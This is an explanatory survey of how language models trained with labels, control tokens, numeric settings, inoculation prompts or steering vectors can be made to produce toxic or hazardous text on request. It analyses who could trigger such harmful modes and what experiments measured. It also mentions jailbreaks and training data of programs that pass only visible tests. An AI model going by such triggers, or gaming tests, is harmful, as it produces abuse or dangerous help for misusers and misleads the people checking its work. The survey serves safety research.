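# Dual-use risk of language models trained to produce harmful attributes on request

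## What it means to train a model to be harmful on request

Language models learn from large collections of text, some of which is abusive, false or dangerous. A developer can delete the harmful text before training. With several training methods, the developer instead keeps this text and labels it, so that the model learns to produce such text when the label is present and avoid it otherwise. These methods are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends, because the label that helps a developer keep a model civil may also help someone else make it abusive.

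*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case. The researchers took 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, and scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how likely text is to be rude or abusive. They put a marker meaning "good" before each sentence with a low score and a marker meaning "bad" before the others, leaving a random 1% unmarked. They then trained a small model to predict the marked text. To generate text, they started with the good marker and set the probability of both markers to zero after that, so the model couldn't write a bad marker and follow it with offensive text. Used this way, the model produced far less offensive text than one trained on the same documents without markers.

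However, the bad marker is still in the model's vocabulary, and the model has learned what tends to follow it. Someone who could put that marker before a prompt might get the text that the good marker prevents.

Researchers call this approach conditional training. The model is trained on text labelled for an attribute, so its output depends on the label it is given. A control token is a special vocabulary item used as the label, like the two markers above. The conditioning interface is whatever selects the attribute when the model is in use. It may be a token, a number, a set of internal values, or a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's text). The harmful mode is the model's behaviour when the harmful label is present, and the default behaviour is its behaviour when that label is absent. A trigger is any input that brings out the harmful mode, whether or not the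 developer intended it to.

### Training stages and measures of harm

Training usually has two stages. Pretraining starts with random weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, often example conversations. Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. Users can sometimes get around this training with a jailbreak, a crafted prompt that bypasses a model's built-in guardrails (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Guardians and Offenders*). Developers can add labels during pretraining or fine-tuning.

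Researchers often measure toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) counts text as toxic if it scores at least 0.5, and reports two statistics that later work often copies. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reaches 0.5.

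Both statistics describe the worst output among many, so they are higher than a plain average would be. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 with no prompt, while the unmarked model of Korbak and colleagues, which has the same design, averaged 0.014. The training text and the classifier differed too, but much of that gap probably comes from the choice of statistic. Classifiers also tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or uses African American English. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgements on two samples of 100 texts and found a correlation of 0.83 for human writing but only 0.65 for GPT-2's output. Small differences between two models' scores therefore deserve little weight.

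Toxicity scores are a poor guide to whether a model will help with a dangerous task, so researchers grade its answers instead. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, asked their models multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, then repeated the questions without the answer options and had another language model sort the replies into correct, refused and incorrect. They also checked the incorrect replies, because a wrong answer can still contain usable dangerous detail. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, give an unsafe reply 0 points, a refusal 1 and a safe, constructive reply 2, then rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. A model that refuses everything therefore scores 0.5, the same as a model that is unsafe half the time and constructive the other half.

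Attack success rate is a more direct measure. It is the share of attacks that produce the harmful output, and it depends heavily on how many attempts count as one attack. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of 25 attempts will succeed about 72% of the time. Compliance is the corresponding rate for harmful requests made without any trick. It matters here because training a model to be harmful when instructed might also make it more likely to follow harmful instructions in general.

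### The family of methods

Before the 2023 experiment, Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 a short extra round of pretraining with control tokens for toxic and non-toxic text, but this had little effect. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked substantially better on single sentences or lines than on whole documents.

The label can also be ordinary English instead of a special token, so anyone can type it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) placed sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post" in front of training samples. They labelled 90% of the samples that scored at least 0.5 on Perspective and 90% of those below 0.1, and left those in between unlabelled. A second version used a short tag with a toxicity number.

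SteerLM, a fine-tuning method from the chip company NVIDIA, made toxicity one of several numeric settings. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, built it in four steps:

1. They trained a model to predict human ratings of a reply on seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. Each attribute is a whole number from 0 to 9.
2. They used this predictor to label conversations from existing datasets.
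3. They fine-tuned a new model to write each reply given the prompt and the seven numbers.
4. They had the new model write fresh replies at the highest quality setting, labelled those with the predictor, and fine-tuned once more.

Whoever runs SteerLM chooses a number for each attribute, and toxicity defaults to 0. To test the toxicity setting, Dong and colleagues used the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model, chosen from those with the worst outcomes. The average Perspective score of SteerLM's replies was 0.063 at setting 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.066 on the same prompts. Higher settings therefore increased toxicity, as intended, but even the maximum raised the average by less than two thirds and left it far below 0.5. A few replies could still have been very abusive. SteerLM and ChatGPT also differ in too many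 ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the toxicity labels.

Dong and colleagues wanted the setting for game characters and for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In their ethics statement, they concede that malicious users might exploit it, and suggest letting users control only some attributes unless they can show an acceptable use. They left hate speech out of the settings because they thought it should always stay off. The follow-up, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), kept toxicity as a setting but fixed it at 0 in normal use. Toxicity is not among the five attributes that annotators rated for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024): helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

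Inoculation prompting is meant for cases where the only available training data teaches a useful skill and a bad habit together. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tune on such data under a prompt that asks for the bad habit, then remove the prompt. In one experiment, the training data contains programs that pass the visible test but do not solve the problem, and the prompt asks for such programs. In another, a model learns from hostile but persuasive Reddit replies under an instruction to write something mean. The harmful mode is a by-product that nobody plans to use. But the instruction is in plain language, and a malicious user may type something like it anyway. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) discusses a system prompt that casts the model as a malicious assistant, and notes that it is both an inoculation prompt and an explicit request for malice.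 When a model misbehaves under such a prompt, it is not immediately clear whether training created a trigger or the model is following the instruction.

Lee and colleagues apply the same idea with a control token. They mark hazardous sentences during continued pretraining, then fine-tune the model to refuse hazardous questions when the token is absent and predict the hazardous answers when it is present.

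Si and colleagues deliberately train a model to have a harmful mode. The model has three safety modes (constructive, unfiltered and refusing), and a random string in the system prompt selects one. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, wrote all three kinds of reply to about 11,000 English prompts. The unfiltered mode is for internal red-teaming, and the refusing mode can take over when a separate filter flags a request. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) places this model among a growing number of configurable safety systems, some of which let an operator write the rules in ordinary language.

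Steering vectors need no labels in the training text. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it runs, to make an attribute stronger or weaker in the output. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), four student annotators compared 50 passages and judged that a related technique made the output less toxic. In principle the same kind of intervention can also make output more toxic, so a model without any control token may still have a usable harmful mode. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by pretraining a model with a separate input channel for 844 features of the upcoming text. The model can draw on this channel as it generates text, but the text cannot directly change the channel's contents. When nobody sets the features, though, the model predicts them from the text so far.

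### Why developers keep the harmful text

The main alternative is filtering the training data, which critics oppose more for the kind of text it removes than for the amount. Only about 4% of the samples in Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus reached a toxicity score of 0.5, but they worried that a model trained without those samples would be worse at detecting bias and abuse. Korbak and colleagues add that filtering can weaken a model's general abilities, make it less robust and amplify existing social biases.

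A stronger claim is that learning an attribute helps a model avoid it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models with more toxic pretraining data classified toxicity better and represented it more distinctly from other features. These models initially wrote more toxic text but responded better to later detoxification, although too much toxic data seemed to reverse the benefit. This is evidence for keeping the data, but only indirectly for labelling it. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument about refusals. Hazardous and harmless biology share a vocabulary, so a model that has learned only to refuse tends to refuse legitimate questions too. They argue that a model that has also learned the hazardous answers can identify more precisely which questions call for them.

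Other reasons are practical. Si and colleagues point to the cost of maintaining a separate model for each safety policy. Castillo and colleagues think control is easy to override because developers usually train for it only in the last 1% of training tokens.

### Three levels of access

How much a harmful mode matters depends on who can trigger it. Most commonly, people send text to a service and read the reply, and some providers also let customers write a system prompt. These users can trigger a mode that responds to a plain English label. They cannot trigger one that requires a secret string unless the string leaks or someone finds an input with the same effect. If the mode uses a control token, whether they can trigger it may depend on the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, because it can convert the typed characters into the real token or break them into ordinary fragments.

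Anyone who controls the serving software, the program that passes text to the model and returns the output, has more power. They can insert control tokens, change a hidden system prompt, choose numeric settings, or remove a block like the one Korbak and colleagues placed on their markers. The provider's staff have this access, and an intruder might gain it.

Someone who holds the weights has the model's parameters on their own machine. They can do everything the serving software allows, and can also steer the model and train it further. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and use the conditioning interface without going through a provider. NVIDIA published a 13-billion-parameter SteerLM model, so the suggested restriction of some settings to approved users could not be enforced on people who downloaded it.

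Safety claims usually assume one of these levels of access. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider controls the software and the tokenizer, and that the attacker sees only output tokens and their scores. They exclude attackers who hold the weights. Si and colleagues likewise rely on strings that stay on the server. Castillo and colleagues test attackers who search for effective text prompts and attackers who optimise "soft prompts", which are numerical inputs that no one can type and that require access to the model's internals.

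### Four comparisons

The answer also depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. Suppose a developer labels the toxic sentences in a corpus and trains a model on all of it. Compared with a model that was never trained on those sentences, this model looks riskier, since it has been trained to produce abuse and has a label that can prompt it. Compared with a model trained on the same sentences without labels, it may look safer, since the unlabelled model can produce abuse without being asked to. Both judgements can be correct, because marginal risk is the harm that a training method makes possible beyond what a comparable model without it already allows.

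Comparing a model trained with labels to one trained on the same data without them best isolates the effect of the labels, because nothing else changes. Comparing it to a model trained on filtered data shows how labelling compares with what a cautious developer might do instead. Filtering also makes the corpus smaller, so Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the toxic samples they removed with non-toxic ones to keep the amount of training equal.

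Refusal training is the usual practice for chat models, so it is the relevant baseline for fine-tuning methods. Lee and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same refusal examples and harmless material as their own model, leaving out only the hazardous answers paired with the token. Any difference between the two models can therefore be attributed to those answers.

The remaining comparison is with the untouched starting model, before anyone applied the method. Lee and colleagues build it into their scores. If *W* is accuracy on hazardous questions and *X* is accuracy on neighbouring harmless ones, then

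safety = 1 − *W*(trained) / *W*(starting)

utility = *X*(trained) / *X*(starting)

and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. For a method that fine-tunes an existing model, this comparison bears most directly on misuse: if the starting model already answers the harmful request, a trigger that produces the same answer adds little. Pretraining from scratch offers no such baseline, because the starting point is a set of random weights that cannot write anything, and the unlabelled model has to take its place.

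Each comparison can be made with or without the harmful label, and the results may differ. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested their models with no label and with the non-toxic label, but not with the toxic one. Korbak and colleagues used the good marker even when they searched for prompts that would provoke harmful output. Such tests measure how well a model behaves when its operator wants it to behave well, but not how it behaves for a misuser, who would choose the harmful label.

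## What the training objective predicts

A language model that learned its pretraining corpus perfectly would produce each kind of text as often as it appears in the corpus, and we could work out the effect of a label using elementary probability. No real model learns this well, but the ideal case shows what conditional training changes and who benefits.

### Separating harmful text without deleting it

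Let *x* be the text so far, *y* a possible continuation, and *c* the label that a classifier would give the continuation. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

where the sum runs over the labels. With two labels, good and bad, the chance of a continuation is the chance that the next segment is good times the chance of that continuation in good text, plus the same product for bad text. A model trained without labels learns only the total on the left. Conditional training teaches the separate parts on the right, and whoever sets the label chooses which part to sample from.

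The harmful part survives because the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is likewise an average of the losses on good and bad text, weighted by how common each is. The loss on bad text falls only if the model gets better at predicting that text after a bad label. Deleting the bad text would remove its loss from the average, whereas labelling the text keeps that loss and ties it to the label.

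Suppose a classifier labels 3% of a hypothetical corpus of one million segments as bad and the rest as good. If 65% of the segments labelled bad and 0.05% of those labelled good are toxic, the corpus contains 19,500 toxic segments with the bad label and 485 with the good label, or about 2% in total. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, getting one toxic output takes 1/*p* attempts on average. That is about 50 attempts for a model trained without labels, 2,000 for the labelled model under the good label, and 1.5 under the bad label.

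Filtering would leave a model with only the 485 missed segments to learn from. In the ideal case, it would be as clean as the labelled model is under the good label, with no bad label for anyone to use.

The formula also predicts how a model behaves without a label. Korbak and colleagues left a random sample of their text unmarked, so that sample has the same mixture as the whole corpus. A perfect model given no marker would therefore be as toxic as one that had never seen markers, and the protection would depend on the operator supplying the good marker. Prabhumoye and colleagues labelled most of their text but not the borderline cases, so a perfect model trained on it and given no label would produce a larger share of borderline text than the corpus contains.

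### How a toxic prompt narrows the gap

The figure of 50 attempts is based on a neutral prompt. A model trained without labels still infers what kind of text it is continuing, and an abusive prompt is strong evidence of bad text. Suppose a prompt is 50 times as likely to occur in bad text as in good text. It raises the odds of bad to good from 3:97 to 150:97, so the chance that the continuation belongs to the bad part is about 61%. If 65% of that part is toxic, as before, the unlabelled model produces toxic text about 39% of the time.

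| Model and condition | Toxic share of outputs | Average attempts per toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| No labels in training, neutral prompt | 2% | 50 |
| No labels in training, toxic prompt | 39% | 2.5 |
| Labelled, good label | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Labelled, bad label | 65% | 1.5 |

With a toxic prompt, the bad label saves about one attempt. The good label becomes much more useful, because it fixes which part of the mixture the model samples from, so the prompt can't change it. The example assumes that prompts have no effect within each part, but in practice a toxic prompt would probably make outputs from even the good part somewhat worse. Still, the ideal case suggests that labels shift control over the output from people who can only write prompts to whoever sets the label.

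Experiments with ordinary models confirm that the prompt strongly affects how toxic the output is. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) 5,000 creative-writing prompts and then 5,000 highly toxic ones. The average toxicity score of its continuations rose from 21.56 to 49.17 out of 100. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), the same model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 99.1% of 1,199 especially provoking prompts, so a harmful label could add little to that rate. The newer Qwen3-4B did so for 63.7% of the prompts, which leaves more room for a label to make a difference. Both models had only been pretrained, so refusal training did not affect these results.

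The mixture formula also limits how much a label can add. Since the total is at least as large as any one of its parts,

p(y | x, c) ≤ p(y | x) / p(c | x)

In the example, bad text is 3% of the corpus, so the bad label can make a given output at most 33 times as likely with a neutral prompt. After the toxic prompt, the limit is about 1.6 times. A label that covers only one segment in 100,000 could make an output up to 100,000 times as likely. Labels for rare material, such as hazardous technical instructions, could therefore matter much more than labels for ordinary abuse, which is easy to get without a label.

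The HelpSteer2 paper (Wang et al.) uses Bayes' rule to restate the same relationship. The probability of a reply given a prompt and a requested attribute is proportional to the probability of the reply without the request, multiplied by the probability that a rater would assign it that attribute. In the ideal case, then, a label only reweights the replies that an unlabelled model trained on the same text could already write, and can't produce one that the unlabelled model would never give.

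### Steering in both directions

Once a model, or a pair of models, gives different scores to tokens in good and bad text, the difference can serve as a control. For each possible next token *v*, let

d(v) = log p(v | x, bad) − log p(v | x, good)

The number *d* is positive if the token is more typical of toxic text. Adding a multiple of *d* to the ordinary model's scores makes toxic text more likely, and subtracting it makes toxic text less likely. Only the sign differs, so a developer who builds a tool to reduce toxic text has also built one that can increase it.

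Xu and colleagues used the same method to make GPT-2's output less toxic and more toxic. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on about 130,000 texts that GPT-2 had generated from toxic prompts, which gave them a deliberately toxic model. At each step, they took the ordinary model's ten most likely tokens and favoured those to which the toxic model gave a low probability, to detoxify, or a high probability, to toxify. On the toxic prompts, detoxifying lowered the average score from 49.17 to 26.09, and toxifying raised it to 57.99. On the creative-writing prompts, detoxifying lowered it from 21.56 to 13.97, and toxifying raised it to only 23.98.

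The increase in toxicity was smaller, probably because the method can only choose among tokens that the ordinary model already ranks highly, and few of those are toxic after a harmless prompt. When the researchers allowed 40 candidates instead of ten, toxicity on the creative-writing prompts rose by 6.81 points instead of 2.42. The toxic model on its own averaged 59.2 on the same prompts, but the comparison is loose because it sampled from its whole vocabulary. The toxic model, though built for detoxification, may thus be more useful to a misuser than the reversed method. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could abuse their method to generate toxic language.

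In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, the two directions are part of the training. The method, LM-Steer, changes each word's output embedding *e*, the list of numbers that the model uses to score that word, to

e + εWe

where *W* is a learned matrix and *ε* is a number that the operator chooses. Reversing the sign of *ε* reverses every adjustment to the scores. The researchers fitted the matrix to non-toxic text with a positive *ε* and to toxic text with a negative one. This amounts to conditional training with a number as the label, except that only a small add-on learns from it. They measured both directions for sentiment. With neutral prompts, about 50% of GPT-2's outputs were positive, and steering GPT-2 Large changed this to 91% or 8%. For toxicity they measured only the reduction, as a deliberate restriction, but a sample sentence in the paper becomes insulting as *ε*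 goes below zero.

Other methods need no toxic training text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. The method starts from a written description of a trait and computes the difference between the averages of two contrasting groups of activations. Adding a negative multiple of this difference suppresses the trait, and a positive multiple should strengthen it.

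In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features, to find features that are more active on toxic text than on neutral text. They then steer against these features at randomly chosen tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. They also used the method to make text more fearful or sad, but did not try to make it more toxic. They warn that someone could steer toward the toxicity features instead, a risk they say applies to all activation steering.

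However, reversing the sign does not always reverse the behaviour. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues, 2026) studied models that generate proteins. The researchers compared the scores of a baseline model with those of a version tuned on toxic proteins, whose weights they did not release. They then steered away from the difference, adapting a technique originally used to amplify such differences. This lowered the rate of predicted toxicity by about 8 to 30 percentage points in four groups of proteins. But when they steered the model's activations instead, predicted toxicity and protein quality both fell whether they added or removed the toxicity direction. They suspect that both interventions simply disrupted the model. A lower toxicity score is therefore weak evidence of control unless the output remains usable.

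Someone who holds the weights can use these methods to build a harmful mode into a model trained without labels, so a ready-made label mostly saves them effort. Most of the methods don't work for someone who can only type prompts. Eshraghi and colleagues stress that theirs needs access to a model's activations. Saglam and Kalogerias reduce toxicity by adjusting the numerical form of the prompt, which requires feeding altered numbers into the model. They note that reversing their procedure would increase toxicity, but see little value in this for a misuser because they work with models that only complete text. Xu and colleagues' method is a partial exception because it needs only the most likely tokens at each step. The GPT-3 service supplied these at the time, though Xu and colleagues had no access to test the method on it.

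### Why inoculation might protect the default

Inoculation prompting resembles conditional training with an English sentence as the label, but Wichers and colleagues propose a different mechanism. Fine-tuning changes a model only where its behaviour differs from the training examples. If the prompt already makes the model show a flaw as strongly as the examples do, training should change the model little.

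Their mathematical sketch uses a numerical scale for how strongly a model shows a trait. Let *T*ₛ be the starting model's level under the inoculation prompt and *T*\* the level in the training examples. They assume that training continues until the model matches the examples under the prompt it was trained with, so its level there changes by *T*\* − *T*ₛ. Some fraction *k* of that change carries over to ordinary prompts:

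change in default behaviour = k (T\* − Tₛ)

Suppose a model starts at 20 out of 100 by default and the examples are at 80. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the default to 80. If an inoculation prompt brings the model to 70 and *k* is 0.9, the default rises by 9 points, to 29. A prompt that brings it to 80 leaves the default unchanged, and one that brings it to 90 lowers the default to 11.

The same assumptions predict how the training affects misuse. Under the prompt that started at 70, the model ends at 80, so someone who types that prompt gains 10 points from the training. Someone who types the prompt that started at 80 gains nothing. According to this account, training with a prompt that already fully elicits the flaw protects the model's default behavior and gives a misuser nothing they couldn't already get.

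A new control token, by contrast, has no meaning at first, so the model starts at 20 with or without it, and training has to move the model by 60 points when the token is present. The default can stay clean only if *k* is close to zero, meaning that almost none of the change carries over. In that case the training has created a harmful mode, because the token now produces behaviour that it did not produce before. Inoculation can protect the default without this separation because the model has little to learn.

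Wichers and colleagues tested the sketch on harmless writing styles. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, write replies with two traits, then fine-tuned the same model on those replies under a prompt that asked for only the unwanted trait. When the replies were playful and brief, and brevity was unwanted, the model learned nearly as much playfulness as it would have from ordinary fine-tuning, and almost no brevity. When the replies were empathetic and playful, and playfulness was unwanted, the model learned neither trait. Playful replies tend to be empathetic already, so the prompt for playfulness elicited both.

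Across eight traits and four combinations of data and prompt, *k* was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower where the effects were large. The model had therefore not just made the traits conditional on the prompt. However, the model also supplied the ratings, and it could already write in all of these styles when asked, so the result may not extend to a behaviour that a model cannot or will not produce before training.

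One result from their main experiments fits the account poorly. None of the inoculation prompts made the untrained Qwen 2 base model write programs that pass only the visible test, perhaps because it had not yet learned to follow instructions. Training with those prompts still protected its default behaviour. If *T*ₛ was no higher than the default, the formula can explain this only with a low *k*. In that case, the model may have learned during training to associate the prompt with the flaw, as it would a control token, which would make the prompt a new trigger in plain English. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to follow requests for the flaw, though Qwen 2 was not one of them.

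A low *k* also has a drawback for the developer. If little of the training carries over to ordinary prompts, the useful skill in the examples will tend to appear only with the training prompt, as the flaw does.

### What theory leaves open

The ideal model always follows its label. Occasional failures to do so would remove much of the protection in the example while barely hindering a misuser. Suppose the labelled model fails to follow its label one time in ten and samples from the whole mixture instead. Under the good label, the average number of attempts per toxic output drops from 2,000 to about 410. Under the bad label, it rises only from 1.5 to 1.7.

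Real labels can be much more blurred than that. Even at the highest toxicity setting, SteerLM's replies had a low average toxicity score. Wang and colleagues point out that the original method does not force replies to match the requested attributes. Their second version samples ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts, uses a model of human ratings to estimate how well each reply fits the request, and trains the model towards the replies that fit best. They applied it only to desirable settings such as high helpfulness, but the mathematics does not require this, so the same procedure could presumably make a harmful setting more reliable too.

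Theory also cannot determine whether refusal training overrides a harmful label. Refusal examples usually have no such label, and the mixture formula does not predict how much they affect the labelled case. That depends on how much learning carries over between contexts. If a lot carries over, refusals learned without the label will also suppress the harmful mode, but harmful habits learned under the label will spread to the model's default behaviour. If little carries over, the default behaviour will stay free of those habits, but the harmful mode may survive refusal training. The amount may differ between the two directions and vary with the model, the label and the kind of harm, so researchers have to measure it in trained models.

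## Experiments that labelled or added toxic text during pretraining

Putting a harmful label before a prompt and scoring the output would directly measure the label's effect, but the main pretraining experiments report no such test. They measured how well a label or steering method keeps toxicity down, which is only indirect evidence of how far the same control could raise it.

### Markers on sentences

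The models that Korbak and colleagues trained in 2023 are small by current standards, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. The researchers compared standard pretraining with five alternatives, each of which uses toxicity scores for the training text:

- Conditional training puts the good or bad marker before each sentence.
- Filtering drops every document whose average score is too high and repeats the remaining documents until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
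- Unlikelihood training treats low-scoring sentences normally. In high-scoring sentences it maximises log(1 − *p*) for each token instead of log *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so the model learns to avoid the tokens it sees there.
- Reward-weighted regression keeps every sentence but multiplies its influence on training by exp(−toxicity/*β*), where *β* is a constant.
- Advantage-weighted regression does something similar, but weights each token by how much better the sentence scored than the model had predicted.

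They then drew 4,096 samples from each model. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. Filtering had the second-lowest toxicity. It may have done worse than conditional training partly because the filter judged whole documents and would have kept an abusive sentence in an otherwise mild one. The weighted methods helped only slightly. For reward-weighted regression, this may be because *β* was set to 1, so the most toxic sentence possible still counted 37% as much as a harmless one.

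Korbak and colleagues report only samples from the conditional model that began with the good marker, so their results don't show how toxic its text was after the bad marker.

The harmful mode may have been fairly mild. The threshold between good and bad was 0.00056, apparently a toxicity probability, and a sentence can score well above that without offending anyone. Much of the text marked bad was therefore probably ordinary. By the mixture argument, a marker that covers a lot of ordinary text can't concentrate abuse very much. A developer who used the bad marker only for clearly abusive sentences would probably get a more toxic harmful mode.

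The researchers also searched for prompts that would provoke toxic output. They started with a pool of difficult prompts and scored each one by the average toxicity of 512 continuations. They then sampled four prompts, favouring those with the highest scores, and had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, write 20 similar ones. They repeated this for ten rounds, and ran the whole procedure ten times per model. The worst prompts they list had an average toxicity score of 0.96 for the standard model, 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model.

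The good marker thus gave real but incomplete protection against someone who could only write prompts. Average scores were still climbing after ten rounds for every method. The search kept the good marker in place throughout, so it tested only the case where a user attacks the model and the operator keeps the marker on.

Unlikelihood training uses the toxic text without creating a label that can be used to request it, but it reduced the model's general ability more than conditional training did. On eight language-understanding tasks, the toxicity models averaged 72.1 after standard training, 71.4 after conditional training and 68.8 after unlikelihood training. The unlikelihood model also did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage. When the aim was to avoid leaking personal information, unlikelihood training was the least robust of the methods.

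Markers worked better when the model had them from the start. Korbak and colleagues added markers to the training of standard models that were already 50% or 90% of the way through. Both ended up more toxic than the model trained with markers throughout. In the test on personal information, the fully marked model reached a given leak rate after ten rounds of hostile prompting, while a late-marked model reached it after one. This may help explain why Gehman and colleagues, who added control tokens only in a short extra round of training, found them less effective than further training on non-toxic text. If more training strengthens the effect of the good marker, it probably strengthens the effect of the bad marker too.

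### Labels in plain English

Prabhumoye and colleagues used larger models, from 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters, and human-readable labels. They gave each model about 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. The table shows toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. The first column of results covers four models that differ in size and amount of training.

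| Training and use | 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters | 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No labels in training | 0.35–0.37 | 0.35 |
| Toxic samples replaced with non-toxic ones | 0.29–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Written labels in training, no label in use | 0.33–0.34 | 0.30 |
| Written labels in training, non-toxic label in use | 0.14–0.15 | 0.11 |

Without a label in the prompt, the models trained with labels were only slightly less toxic than the ordinary models and more toxic than those trained on filtered data. Nearly all of the benefit came from adding the non-toxic label to the prompt, so it depends on the operator doing this every time.

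The labelled models' lead over the filtered ones is not quite a like-for-like result, because the filter removed samples that scored at least 0.5, whereas the non-toxic label marked samples below 0.1. Only about 35% of the corpus scored below 0.1, so a filter with that threshold would have discarded the rest. When Prabhumoye and colleagues lowered the filter's threshold to 0.35, the smallest model's toxicity probability fell to 0.23. The practical advantage of labels is that a developer can set a strict standard for the output and still train on the whole corpus.

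These figures also give a rough idea of how much the label slows down a persistent user. If all prompts were alike and attempts were independent, a toxicity probability of 0.36 over 25 attempts would mean that about 1.8% of single attempts succeed, and a probability of 0.15 would mean about 0.65%. With the non-toxic label, a user would therefore need nearly three times as many attempts on average. Real prompts vary widely, so some would need far fewer attempts and others far more.

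Prabhumoye and colleagues deliberately did not test the model with the toxic label, because they wanted to encourage non-toxic continuations. In their discussion of limitations, they accept that the toxic label would make the model generate toxic text, so the labels can be used to increase toxicity as well as reduce it. They do not measure how much toxic text the model would generate.

One of their side experiments suggests that the models did learn the toxic label, even though it appeared on only 3.73% of the training samples. The researchers also trained versions in which the non-toxic label was about equally rare, at 3.8%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, adding this rare label to prompts still cut toxicity probability to between 0.15 and 0.18, compared with 0.37 for models trained without labels. In the smaller models, it fell only to between 0.23 and 0.25, so larger models may need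 fewer labelled examples to learn a harmful mode. Korbak and colleagues also mention that Google's PaLM 2 (2023) got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining text.

A user needs no special access to type a written label, so the missing test matters more here than for a special token. An operator could put the non-toxic label before every prompt, but a user could still type the toxic one after it. It is unknown which label would have more effect on the output.

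### Adding toxic text without a label

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard tested a different reason for keeping toxic text. They suspected that a model trained on very little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, so any attempt to suppress toxicity also disturbs unrelated features.

Their argument starts from the idea that a model represents a feature as a direction in its activations, which are long lists of numbers. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as

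Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. They take the absolute value because a direction exactly opposite to another is not independent of it. Pushing activations along a highly entangled direction changes at least one other feature as well.

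Some overlap is unavoidable. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, average entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

when *N* is larger than *M*. The researchers built a tiny model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43. Its training data came from three artificial sources of token sequences, one of them under-represented. They varied the amount of data from that source and trained the model ten times on each mixture. Features from the rare source began with unusually high entanglement, which dropped sharply as their share of the data grew. It approached the average for the other features, about 0.8.

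They then trained real language models using the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so a loss of good data can't explain the results. They added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percentage points, from 0% to 25%, for a total of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and trained twice on each mixture.

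To check whether toxic data improved the representation, the researchers trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They ran 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, through two of the models. For each attention head, a small component within a layer, they trained a probe to tell toxic from benign text. Probes on the model with 25% toxic data were more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval for the average gain of 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. The average gain was small, but that model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, and steering uses only the best heads.

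The researchers also identified the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the probe's direction. About 6 of these were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the other. Both checks support the hypothesis, although neither measures entanglement directly.

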